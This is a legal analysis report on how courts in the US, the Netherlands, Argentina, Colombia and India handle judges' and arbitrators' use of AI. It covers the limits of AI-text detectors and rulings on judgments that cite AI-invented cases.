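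### Why ChatGPT's opinion is weak evidence

When a user asks ChatGPT whether a passage is AI-generated, it predicts a likely answer rather than searching a record of everything it has written. It can be as wrong about who wrote a paragraph as it was about the precedents in the Mata case. The answer may change if the user rephrases the question or asks again.

The reasons ChatGPT gave were awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation. People writing in a hurry make the same mistakes, and recent chatbots are more often fluent than incoherent. The clerk had also submitted only one paragraph, chosen because it already looked suspicious. Morrow explained that the rest of the award was confidential and ChatGPT was not a secure place for it. This was responsible, but it meant ChatGPT could not compare the paragraph with the rest of Saydah's writing, as a human expert would want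 to do.

Chatbots can serve as detectors if researchers measure how often they err. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports how often several models, told to answer only "AI or Human", labelled human articles as AI. As the title indicates, light polishing by AI was enough to cause errors. Nobody measured the error rate for the clerk's question, so a court could not know how much weight to give the answer.

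### How reliable AI-text detectors are

Purpose-built detectors are better. Many of them use a language model to measure how predictable each word of a text is, because AI systems tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others learn the difference from large sets of labelled examples. The developer sets a threshold above which the detector flags a text. Researchers often set it so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, an error called a false positive. *AEyeDE*, a 2026 paper that proposes a new detector, uses this rate and calls false positives "unacceptable" in academic or forensic settings.

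The best commercial AI detectors do very well under favourable conditions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent AI models, and neither made an error. This is strong evidence that they can separate wholly human from wholly AI text. But a perfect score on 200 human texts is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, and the human texts came from a public benchmark that a detector's developers may have used in training.

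*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on university admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so there was little doubt that people wrote them. Both products had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a positive. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. Courts would most often have to consider mixed authorship, since an arbitrator is more likely to use AI for some passages than for the whole award.

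Small changes to a text can also make a detector much less accurate. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to a 1% false-positive rate and then altered the human-written texts. After paraphrasing, the rate rose to 20% for the worst detector and 14% for Binoculars, but fell to zero for two others. Swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets made two detectors flag about 70% of human texts, and adding invisible characters made one flag 98%. Such changes can occur without anyone trying to fool a detector. An arbitrator may run a draft through a rephrasing tool, and converting a scanned award into text can leave stray characters behind.

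Detectors can also miss AI-written text, especially if an arbitrator disguises it, so a negative result does not prove that the arbitrator worked without AI. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) reports that GPTZero caught 82% of passages written by the AI model DeepSeek after ordinary paraphrasing, but only 52% after a tool had rewritten them to sound human.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that false positives remain a major problem even for Pangram under some definitions of AI text, and recommends building detectors for specific uses. Neither the essay study nor *Synthetic Sources?* tested arbitration awards. Legal writing is full of stock phrases, which could make a human-written award look unusually predictable to a detector.

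### How a small error rate misleads

The probability that a flagged award is AI-written depends on the share of awards that AI wrote as well as the false-positive rate. A 1% false-positive rate therefore does not mean that a flagged award is 99% likely to be AI-written.

Suppose that arbitrators issue 1,000 awards and that AI wrote 20 of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written awards and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones would flag 18 of the 20, along with about 10 of the 980 that people wrote. About 65% of the flagged awards would be AI-written, and the rest would be false accusations. The table shows how that percentage changes under other assumptions, with the detector still catching 90% of AI-written awards.

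| Share of awards that AI wrote | Human awards wrongly flagged | Correct flags per 1,000 awards | False flags per 1,000 awards | Chance that a flagged award is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 30% | 1% | 270 | 7 | 97% |

Researchers who measure AI text on the web face the same difficulty. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the detector's rates of false positives and false negatives and corrects its totals for them. A court cannot do this for awards, which are mostly confidential, so nobody knows how many were written by AI.

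The last row shows why other evidence matters. If an arbitrator admits to using ChatGPT, is in a hurry and writes unsourced facts, AI involvement might be 30% likely before any test. A flag from a good detector would then be persuasive, but only if the party ran the test once, on the whole award. With a 1% false-positive rate, testing 100 human-written paragraphs separately gives about a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. A judge should therefore ask how many passages and detectors a party tried before getting the result it submitted.

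Even a correct flag from an AI detector would show only where the words came from, not whether the arbitrator had reached the decision before using AI to write it up. Courts have treated that question as decisive for human assistants.

### What happened when linguists analysed the Yukos awards

The best-known attempt to prove hidden authorship from writing style concerned a human assistant. In 2014, three arbitrators sitting in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, partly because it believed that the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had written much of them. The tribunal had introduced him as a contact for the parties' enquiries.

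Russia first became suspicious because of Valasek's bills. According to *The Fourth Man* (2017), a post on an international economic law blog, he billed over a million dollars, and Russia's lawyer said that Valasek had spent about 50% more time on the case than the average arbitrator. The tribunal refused to itemise his hours because its deliberations were confidential.

Russia then hired two linguists, who compared the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and each of the arbitrators. Both claimed more than 95% certainty. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that Carole Chaski attributed at least 60% to 70% of three central chapters to Valasek, while Walter Daelemans put the figure at 41% or more. An opposing expert criticised Chaski's method. The comparison still had a firmer basis than a test for AI, because there were only four plausible authors and the linguists had writing samples from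 all of them, whereas a user can ask any of dozens of models to write in almost any style.

The first court annulled the awards in 2016 for other reasons and did not consider Valasek's role. The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated them in 2020 without having to decide whether the linguists were right. Advocate General Paul Vlas (2021) explains in his advice to the Dutch Supreme Court that the appeal judges assumed Valasek had contributed major parts of the three chapters, so they saw no need to question him or the experts. They held that even if he had supplied drafts, this did not show that he had made the decisions or taken final responsibility for them.

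The appeal court held that the arbitrators should have told the parties fully about Valasek's drafting, but that this breach was not serious enough to annul the awards. Vlas agreed. He found no general rule against letting an assistant draft substantive parts of an award, though an award could be annulled if the arbitrators had blindly adopted the text. The challenger must prove that they did. Vlas accepted that this is never easy to prove, but thought the burden justified because the accusation is so grave.

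The Supreme Court rejected the complaint in November 2021, leaving open only an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud. *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Wilts, 2025) reports that the court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025.

Under the Dutch approach, LaPaglia would have lost even if a perfect detector had shown that ChatGPT wrote parts of the award. He would have needed evidence that Saydah adopted its text without thinking about it. The mistakes in the award are some evidence of that, and would have helped him more than any analysis of style. The approach is hard on challengers, though, because the court asked Russia to prove what happened inside the tribunal but declined to hear the witness who knew.

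### Whether a party can obtain drafts and prompts

An arbitrator's dated drafts and prompts would settle most of these questions, as they would have in Quebec. Using AI could leave better evidence than using a human assistant, since nobody kept a transcript of what Valasek and the arbitrators said to each other.

Losing parties can rarely get such material. US courts generally refuse to let them question arbitrators about how they reached a decision, partly because every losing party would want to question them. California's Evidence Code goes further and treats arbitrators as incompetent to testify in later civil cases about what they did or decided, with a few exceptions such as conduct that could be a crime. LaPaglia's case ended before any court had to consider whether he could see Saydah's files.

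A court could still allow a narrow enquiry. Questions about whether Saydah used ChatGPT, on which dates and for which pages concern his conduct, while his prompts about Valve's market share come much closer to his reasoning. A judge might require him to answer the questions about conduct under oath, or read the prompts privately before deciding what the parties may see. Even for this, the challenger would need solid evidence that something went wrong, and in most cases only an obvious error in the award will provide it. No rule on secret deliberations protects litigants' own prompts.

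Parties have a better chance of establishing whether AI was used before the award than after it. Bloomberg Government reports that the American Arbitration Association's guidance requires disclosure of AI tools to the parties. A party can ask about these tools at the first hearing, and a false answer would be far easier to attack later than silence.

### California's 2026 law

California has since enacted the rule that LaPaglia wanted a court to find in his contract. SB 574, which became law on 30 September 2026, prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Ordinary California statutes passed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill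 would also have required judges to disclose whether they had relied on generative AI, but the legislature replaced that requirement with an instruction to the state's Judicial Council to revisit its own standard.

The prohibition closely follows guidelines that the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center published in 2024, so careful arbitrators should recognise it. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, predicted that an early version would make the association's AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable". A ban on delegating "any part" of the decision could plausibly cover the award that the model drafts for a human arbitrator to approve.

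If the law had applied to Saydah, the outside-the-record rule would have suited LaPaglia best. He would still have had to prove that the passages about Roblox or Sony came from ChatGPT and that Saydah had not disclosed this, but not that ChatGPT decided the case. The summary of the law includes no new ground for vacating an award, so a challenger would probably have to argue that a breach counts as misconduct or an excess of powers.

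The law may also be challenged. Horton warns that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. A disclosure duty seems safer than a ban when both parties have knowingly agreed to let AI help decide their case.

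## The Argentine robbery conviction annulled over ChatGPT

On 4 June 2025 Carlos Richeri, a judge in the town of Esquel in Argentina's Chubut province, convicted Raúl Payalef of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. On 15 October the local criminal appeal chamber annulled the conviction because Richeri had left a chatbot's message in his written reasons, which showed that he had used AI. The case became widely known for the annulment, and *Incident 1257* (2025), its entry in the AI Incident Database, still ends at that point. But on 13 March 2026 Chubut's highest court reversed the annulment, holding that unrecorded use of AI does not void a judgment unless it causes real harm.

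### How the chatbot's message came to light

In November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. Police collected footage from three nearby cameras, and an officer said he recognised Payalef and his grey Renault Clio in it. A forensic examiner found the images too poor for a full comparison but thought the man in them closely resembled Payalef. Three defence witnesses said he was at work in another area.

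His lawyer, Horacio Hernández, asked Richeri to exclude the footage and the examiner's report. He complained that he had never seen formal records of how police copied the footage, and that the report was dated five days after the examination he had been told to expect. Richeri rejected both objections in part IV of his judgment. The line above that part's heading read, in Spanish, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

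The full decision, Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), shows that the defence had not raised the point. Hernández's appeal challenged the evidence and the prison term. The three appeal judges noticed the ChatGPT sentence while reviewing the reasoning he had challenged, and annulled the conviction on their own initiative. The decision does not record them asking Richeri or the parties about it, so they decided the appeal on an issue neither side had argued.

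The reviewing judges never learned which tool Richeri had used. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) says it was "presumably" ChatGPT. Judge Martín Zacchino considered whether a human assistant might have written the ruling, but Richeri had no such staff, and the neutral Spanish was typical of chatbots. This is much stronger evidence of AI use than LaPaglia had. Richeri was an unlikely person to make the mistake, because he was a former prosecutor who had worked on cybercrime and taught courses on digital evidence.

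### The four defects

The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025), adopted two months before the conviction, lets judges use generative AI to help with drafts. They must review everything it produces, protect confidential data and never delegate a decision to it. The three appeal judges wrote separate opinions, but all assessed Richeri's conduct under these rules.

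They objected first that he had not disclosed his use of AI. He did not mention a tool in the judgment or explain what he had asked it to do.

As a result, they could not trace Richeri's reasoning. Zacchino examined the leftover sentence phrase by phrase. "Re-edited" could mean harmless tidying. "Without citations" suggested that sources had been removed, so a reader could no longer check them. "Copy and paste" showed that AI had produced some of the text, but not how much. Judge Hernán Dal Verme thought Richeri might have used AI to polish his own prose or let it make the decision for him. Dal Verme treated reasons of unknown origin as bare assertion, which Chubut's criminal procedure code does not accept as reasons. He also asked whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's earlier conviction, and whether that had influenced its answer on the evidence.

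The third defect, the lack of human review, is the best proven, since a judge who had read the page carefully would have deleted the stray sentence. Zacchino also noted in a footnote that part IV describes the camera footage as presented and played at the trial, though the prosecution never played it. Richeri may have made that mistake without the chatbot, but a false statement about the trial in the passage it edited is better evidence of poor checking than the stray sentence.

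Finally, part IV named the police officer, the examiner and Payalef, and the judges inferred that Richeri had typed those names into the chatbot. He probably had, though he could have added them afterwards. Nobody knew whether the tool was secure. This defect has little to do with whether Payalef had a fair trial, and it fits better in a disciplinary case.

Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, found it probable that Richeri had delegated the decision. Dal Verme left that question to the provincial Superior Court. The judges agreed that they could not establish whether Richeri had done so. In Esquel this uncertainty counted against the state, whereas in the Yukos case the Dutch courts expected Russia to prove what the tribunal's assistant had done. Holding the uncertainty against the state is easier to justify when the decision sends someone to prison.

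The judges ordered a new trial before another judge. They barred the prosecution from using the new trial to show the footage it had omitted from the first. Hernández had asked for an acquittal, but Dal Verme refused because the fault was not the prosecution's.

### Whether silence alone would have been enough

The directives contain no express duty to disclose. Estefanía derived one from the principles of transparency and supervision, but she relied on all the defects together. Zacchino said the leftover sentence was not enough to void the judgment, because the directives allow judges to use AI. Neither opinion would support annulling a judgment because a judge secretly used a chatbot to correct spelling.

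Dal Verme came closest to treating the failure to disclose AI use as enough for annulment. He wrote that the omission directly affected the judgment's reasons, though his main concern was that Richeri had used AI on a point that decided the case. Richeri could also have disclosed most of what Zacchino found missing (the program, the data entered, the instructions and the precautions). On the chamber's reasoning, then, failure to disclose would probably have been enough where AI helped to write the reasons on a decisive issue, because it made those reasons untraceable. A note saying only "I used ChatGPT" would not have cured the problem.

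That still falls short of automatic nullity of the French kind. The chamber's approach has a practical weakness. As Estefanía acknowledged, nobody would have discovered the use of ChatGPT without the leftover sentence. The chamber could also have asked Richeri for his conversation with the chatbot before concluding that nobody could trace his reasoning.

### Why the Superior Court reversed the annulment

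The prosecutors appealed. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut applied a materiality test in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Chubut's code allows a court to annul a judgment only if an irregularity affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Judges have an official duty to follow the directives on AI, but breaking them is not in itself a ground for annulment.

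The court then limited appeals to reviewing whether a judge's published reasons are logical, sufficient and consistent. Appeal judges may not review how he arrived at them, because deliberation is secret and a judge need not account for the materials he used or rejected. The appeal chamber should therefore have accepted that the reasons were Richeri's own.

The Quebec court also relied on the secrecy of deliberations, but Justice Sheehan treated it as a reason to keep AI out of the decision, whereas in Chubut it is a reason to keep the parties from seeing evidence of what AI did.

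The Superior Court was right that failing to reconstruct a judge's work does not prove that a machine did it. Its solution is harder to defend, because the court requires human control to be "real, critical" and to come before the judgment, yet denies the defendant the only material likely to show whether the judge exercised that control. If an appeal court must accept that the reasons belong to whoever signed them, a claim that the judge delegated the work to a machine can hardly ever succeed.

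Challengers can still attack errors visible in the text, such as the false statement about the footage. Hernández had complained at the appeal hearing that nobody had shown the footage. A new panel could weigh the false statement as an ordinary flaw in the reasoning without deciding who wrote it. The Superior Court did not mention the error.

Other Argentine courts are moving in the same direction. In a case about a lawyer's AI-written appeal, a criminal appeal court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, held that using AI is not in itself a ground for nullity and that the consequences depend on harm (Diario Judicial, 2026). A stricter rule would put many judgments at risk. BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that administrative courts in the province of Río Negro prepared 3,461 of 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. La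 Pampa now requires its judges to label documents prepared with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

### What became of Payalef and Richeri

The reversal cancelled Payalef's new trial, and he also lost the ban on showing the omitted footage there. His original appeal went back to the Esquel chamber, where different judges had to decide it and treat the Superior Court's view of AI as binding. The account in *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, July 2026) ends at that stage, with no decision yet on whether the evidence supports the conviction.

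The disciplinary question is also unresolved, as far as public accounts show. The chamber had sent the file to the Superior Court to investigate Richeri's conduct, and the reversal did not cancel this referral, which Giammalva Bonfigli describes as still open. The court's role is delicate because it wrote the directives, ruled that breaking them did not void the conviction, and must now decide whether to sanction Richeri for breaking them.

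On 19 November 2026 Chubut's Council of the Magistracy, which handles misconduct complaints against judges, shelved a separate complaint against Richeri by three lawyers. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) lists charges that include selling online litigation courses, remarks on social media and failing to step aside from a case, but none that concern AI.

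### The Colombian judge who quoted ChatGPT openly

In January 2023 a judge in Colombia, Juan Manuel Padilla, included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in a judgment. A mother had asked for her autistic son to be exempted from charges for medical appointments, therapy and transport, which the family could not afford. Padilla ruled for the child. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* quotes him as saying that judges could rely on such tools to make drafting easier, without being replaced by them.

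The Constitutional Court selected the case for review because Padilla had used ChatGPT. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, issued on 2 August 2024, it found that he had not breached the right to due process. He had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot, so the tool had not replaced him.

The judgment stood because of the timing, and disclosure helped by letting the court examine what Padilla had asked. But the reasoning has a weakness. The chatbot's answers come after the legal argument in his text, which does not prove that he wrote the argument first. He also asked the chatbot whether courts should grant claims of this kind, which is very close to the question he had to decide.

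Richeri might have passed the same test. He had announced his verdict orally at the end of the trial and promised written reasons later. Dal Verme found in the record of that hearing that Richeri had already declared both pieces of evidence valid, though without explaining why. Under the Colombian approach, that is decent evidence that he made the decision before the chatbot edited part IV. But unlike Padilla's readers, who could see what the chatbot had contributed, Richeri's readers could not tell whether his explanation was his own.

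### What the Colombian court required of judges

The court did not approve everything that Padilla had done as a model for others. It set out twelve principles for judges who use AI, including transparency, responsibility, privacy, verification and human control. The most important for later challenges are these:

- judges must state that they used AI, how far, and where its results appear in the case, so that the parties can contest them;
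- they must be able to account for where the information came from, and must check it;
- AI may not replace human reasoning in weighing evidence or deciding the case.

The court was most comfortable with using AI for administrative tasks and for correcting or summarising text. It warned that using AI to interpret facts or resolve cases could infringe the right to be judged by the lawful judge. According to Giammalva Bonfigli, the court held that a decision made without a human judge's own assessment would be invalid, and stressed that ChatGPT's answers are not a source of law.

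The court did not say that every undisclosed use voids a judgment. A judge who hid a consultation like Padilla's would break the duty of transparency, but the test for annulment would still be whether the tool had replaced the judge. Concealment would make that much harder to determine, and the court did not decide whom the doubt should count against. The Esquel chamber and the Chubut Superior Court later gave opposite answers to that question.

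Disclosure in the judgment also comes too late for the parties to respond before the judge decides. That matters most when a judge uses AI to settle a question of fact. Boada and Marquez (2024) examine another Colombian ruling, in which the court used ChatGPT to analyse how the alcohol a victim had drunk affected the events. They discuss the ruling in terms of the parties' right to contest evidence and the rule against judges relying on private knowledge. Naming the chatbot does not solve that problem, because the parties still could not question its analysis as they could have questioned an expert witness who gave the same opinion.

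### Colombia since the ruling

The court ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers Colombia's courts, to circulate the ruling. In September 2024 the council sent *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) to judicial staff across the country, with a question-and-answer guide, and in December it adopted its own guidelines on AI.

Sanctions have since extended to lawyers. El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT* reports that in order AC739-2026, the civil chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court fined a lawyer 15 times the monthly minimum wage. The lawyer had challenged a Villavicencio court's judgment without checking the AI-generated legal material in the filing, some of which did not exist. Giammalva Bonfigli argues that courts should hold judges to the same standard whether a clerk or a chatbot helped them. Under that standard, anyone must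 be able to verify that the judge critically checked the draft. Padilla's judgment meets only half of it, because it reproduces ChatGPT's output but does not show how he checked it.

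## India's rule that a decision citing invented cases is void

Courts in Quebec and Chubut considered whether the use of AI had done real harm before deciding whether a judgment or award should stand. Since July 2026, India's Supreme Court, whose rulings bind every other court in the country, has treated decisions that rely on invented cases as void, even if the invented case made no difference to the result. The two judges who adopted this rule first encountered the problem in a small dispute about evidence in a land case.

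### Four invented rulings in Vijayawada

Sure Mallikarjuna Rao and another plaintiff sued Gummadi Usha Rani and others in Vijayawada, in the state of Andhra Pradesh, for an injunction over a piece of land. The trial court sent a lawyer to inspect the land and report whether it fell within a plot that one of the defendants had bought in 1989. The defendants asked the court to strike out the report, saying the lawyer had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not brought an official surveyor, even though the state's High Court had ordered it.

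On 19 August 2025 the trial judge refused to remove the report. She held that bare allegations of collusion were not enough and that the report should be weighed at trial with the other evidence. She cited four Supreme Court rulings, one with the year 1071. The defendants' lawyer could not find any of the four by name or reference number.

When the defendants challenged the ruling, the High Court obtained an explanation from the judge with a single order. The reviewing courts in Quebec and Chubut never obtained such an explanation. The judge reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the references were genuine, but had since searched the law journals and official databases without finding them. In its summary of her report, the High Court did not mention what she typed into the tool or whether she had already reached her decision when she consulted it.

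High Court judge Tilhari upheld her order on 21 January 2026 in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*. He held that citing nonexistent rulings does not undo an order if the judge stated the law correctly and applied it correctly to the facts. He would have set the order aside if the invented rulings had led her to misstate or misapply the law. He then cited two real Supreme Court judgments that supported her. They treat a lawyer's report like the one in this case as evidence that the parties may dispute and that does not bind the court. The defendants had lost nothing, because they could still question its author at trial.

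This is a materiality test that looks only at the outcome. It suited the Vijayawada order because settled law supported what the judge had done and nobody's rights had yet been decided. It also meant the defendants were given real authorities supporting the order only after they had gone to a higher court and lost.

The defendants went on to the Supreme Court of India, where Justices Pamidighantam Sri Narasimha and Alok Aradhe took up the case because of how the judge had reached her decision, not because of its merits. Their interim order in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), issued on 27 February, declares that a decision based on invented judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences will follow, though it does not specify them. The order also barred the trial court from relying on the disputed report for the time being,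 gave notice to the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India, and appointed a senior barrister, Shyam Divan, to assist the court.

There is no public sign that the case has ended. In late March, other Supreme Court judges hearing a different case said the court was "already seized of this matter", according to Supreme Today's *Supreme Court Sounds Alarm on AI's Fake Judgment Menace*. Narasimha and Aradhe then settled the general question in a separate case. The Vijayawada order is very unlikely to survive under the rule they adopted there, but no reported ruling has set it aside.

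### Six false citations and the "iota" rule

The Supreme Court of India decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* on 2 July 2026. The bank had lent money to a utilities company, and another company in the same group, Essel Infraprojects, had guaranteed the loans. The borrower defaulted, and in August 2024 the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai, which handles corporate insolvencies, opened insolvency proceedings against Essel and appointed a professional to run them. Pooja Ramesh Singh, one of Essel's suspended directors, appealed. She argued that a corporate restructuring had moved Essel's liabilities to another company, and that the bank had given up the guarantee because a 2017 letter renewing the loan did not mention it.

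The appeal tribunal dismissed her case in September 2025. It relied on a clause in the guarantee saying that a merger would not end it, and it also repeated six precedents that the Mumbai tribunal had cited. Before the Supreme Court, Singh's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, said that these were fake and probably AI-generated. The judges checked for themselves and found three kinds of error:

- three of the cases did not exist at all;
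- two were real cases with correct references, but the paragraphs quoted from them were invented;
- one had a real reference number that belonged to a differently named case, and the quoted paragraph was invented too.

Looking up the references would have confirmed that two of the cases were real, but a reader had to open the judgments and search for the text to discover that the paragraphs attributed to them were invented.

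The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. Nobody disputed that the material was false. The judgment records no explanation from the tribunal's members, so how they used AI remains unknown, but this did not matter under the rule the court adopted.

The court held that a decision supported by such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected it directly, indirectly or not at all. Courts must set aside a decision if even "an iota" of invented material has entered the decision-making process. The judges compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands. They did not mention Tilhari's judgment, but their rule is plainly incompatible with his test.

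They set aside both tribunals' orders, twenty-two months after the first was issued, and expressed no view on whether Essel owed the money. They asked the Mumbai tribunal to decide the bank's application again, preferably within two weeks, and the parties had to leave things as they stood until then.

The wording of the rule leaves its scope somewhat unclear. The sentence about an iota, read alone, could cover a decision in which the judge notices a fake case in a lawyer's brief and rejects it, since that case has in a sense entered the process. The court probably did not mean this, because it also said that its ruling concerns presenting or relying on fake material "as if it were a court precedent". But that limit may exclude an order that relies on an invented witness statement and no false precedent, although an invented fact can do a party more harm than an invented case.

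It is also unclear whether a decision that counts as "no decision" can be challenged at any time or only within a deadline. In Kiran Singh v. Chaman Paswan (1954), the Supreme Court held that a judgment given without jurisdiction is a nullity, and that the losing party may raise this even when the winner tries to enforce it. If a judgment with an invented citation is a nullity in the same sense, people could attack it years after the time for appeal had run out. The July ruling refers to setting such decisions aside, which suggests that somebody must still bring a timely challenge. But the court did not say so, or say what happens to steps that an insolvency professional has already taken under a void order.

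### Customs and tax officers

Two months later another pair of judges applied the rule to a government official's decision. In October 2025 a senior customs officer in Surat had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya 4,252,799,100 rupees for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown to pay a lower tariff. The Gujarat High Court upheld the penalty in January 2026. Gadiya then told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles the officer cited.

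Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India*, wrote that the judges had checked each case the officer had cited. Some did not exist or had fake references. Others were real but did not support the officer's points, and Datta attributed these errors to AI too. He quoted the July rule and declined to consider whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds. On 2 September he set aside the penalty and the High Court's judgment. A different officer of the same rank must decide the matter again. Datta left it to the officer's superiors to consider disciplinary action. He accepted that AI could help speed up decisions, and mentioned the draft regulations on AI in courts that the Supreme Court had recently released for comment.

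Sending the case to a new officer improves on the July order, which returned the bank's application to the same tribunal without requiring different members. An officer who has already imposed a penalty may simply look for real cases to support it.

The precedent is less tested than its breadth suggests, because the government's lawyer did not defend the order. Nobody argued that the real authorities it cited were enough to support it, or that the evidence about the diamonds was enough by itself. The ruling also extends the rule, without discussion, to real cases cited for points they do not support. People often make that error, and nobody treats it as making a decision void. If the error voids an order only when AI made it, challengers will again have to prove that AI was used, as LaPaglia tried to do in California. Officers who misread a case themselves would have an incentive to admit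 it.

Tax officers had cited invented cases before the Supreme Court intervened, and existing law was enough to deal with it. Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* describes a 2025 case in which an officer assessed the income of KMG Wires at 279.1 million rupees, against the 30.9 million the company had declared. He cited three nonexistent rulings to justify part of the increase and ignored a supplier's detailed reply confirming the transactions. The Bombay High Court found a fundamental breach of natural justice, the principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides. It ordered the officer to start again and to give the company at least seven days' notice of any ruling he meant to rely on.

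That order addresses the problem before it does harm. A company that receives the list of cases a week in advance can look them up, and an officer who has to send the list has good reason to check it first. The company could also spot a real case that does not support the officer's point.

A tax officer in Surat, Gujarat, cancelled a business's registration for goods and services tax in an order that relied exclusively on AI-generated case law. He told the Gujarat High Court that he was a probationer, apologised, and attended a training programme on using AI to draft orders, as LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports. The state itself asked for the case to start again, and in August the court quashed the cancellation, the refusal to reverse it, the appeal decision and the original notice to the business. By then the state had instructed its tax officers to check every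 authority against official sources and to reproduce the original paragraph wherever an AI tool had paraphrased a ruling. Reproducing the original paragraphs would have exposed the invented quotations in the Mumbai insolvency order. The court made the instructions enforceable, so an officer who ignores them is in contempt.

### The case for automatic nullity

The best argument for India's rule is that it avoids the question of how an invented case influenced the judge, which nobody can reliably measure. In Quebec, Justice Sheehan could only infer that influence, and Chubut's highest court barred appeal judges from looking behind the published reasons. Asking the decision-maker is easy, as the Andhra Pradesh High Court showed, but a judge who has just admitted an embarrassing mistake will naturally say that it changed nothing, and may sincerely believe it.

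The rule is also easy to apply. A challenger can prove online that a case does not exist, without an expert or access to the judge's computer. Lower courts do not have to decide how important an invented case must be to void a decision. The higher court saves time because it does not have to study the merits. Datta undid a penalty of more than four billion rupees in only four pages.

Treating the decision as void also deters carelessness. Checking that a case exists takes minutes, and a judge who skips the check risks losing all the work. Under Tilhari's test, a judge who is confident of the result has less reason to check, because a higher court will supply the missing authorities. The stricter rule also protects losing parties, who are entitled to a first decision that rests on real law. An appeal in which somebody else finds the reasons is a poor substitute, especially for those who cannot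 afford to appeal.

Deterrence, however, depends on who bears the burden of a voided decision. In the Surat case, the customs department lost a large penalty because of its own officer's mistake, and it can train or discipline its staff. In the insolvency case, the burden fell on the bank, which had cited nothing false. The judges said that those responsible must face consequences, but they told only the Bar Council, which disciplines lawyers, to act. They ordered nothing against the tribunal's members, and according to the bank's affidavit, no lawyer on its side was at fault.

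### The case for a materiality test

The bank's position illustrates the main objection to automatic nullity. A party can argue its case honestly, win on good grounds, and still lose the judgment because the judge cited cases a chatbot invented. It must then pay lawyers and find its witnesses again, and if the judgment was for money, the other side may have spent it. The bank had a reasonable answer to the restructuring argument that did not depend on any precedent, because the guarantee expressly said that a merger would not end it. Under Tilhari's test, the appeal tribunal's decision might well have survived on that point, but the Supreme Court never reached it.

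Delay matters most when one side benefits from it, such as a debtor facing insolvency or a trader facing a fine. Under India's rule, one false reference anywhere in a long judgment is enough to start again. A losing party therefore has a reason to check every citation, which is healthy, but also a reason to stay silent about a false one until raising it would help. It could lose its first appeal on the merits and raise the false citation in the next. Under England's arbitration law, a party loses the right to complain if it could reasonably have discovered the problem earlier, but the July ruling contains no such limit.

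The rule could even reward the person who caused the error. Suppose a defendant's brief cites an invented case on an uncontroversial point, the judge copies it into the judgment, and the defendant loses for other reasons. Read literally, the rule lets the defendant have the judgment set aside because of their own false citation. An Indian court would probably refuse, but it would have to create an exception, and exceptions would reduce the certainty that is one of the rule's main attractions.

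### One judgment under both rules

Suppose a steel merchant sues a builder for two million rupees. The builder says the steel was rusty and that the company rejected the delivery four months later. The law gives buyers a reasonable time to reject goods. The judge finds that four months was too long and orders the builder to pay. The judgment cites eight cases, one of them invented.

Suppose first that the invented case says a signed delivery note is evidence of delivery, a point the builder never disputed. Under automatic nullity, the merchant must go through a new trial because of a citation the judgment did not need. The judgment would stand under the materiality test, and that seems to wrong no one.

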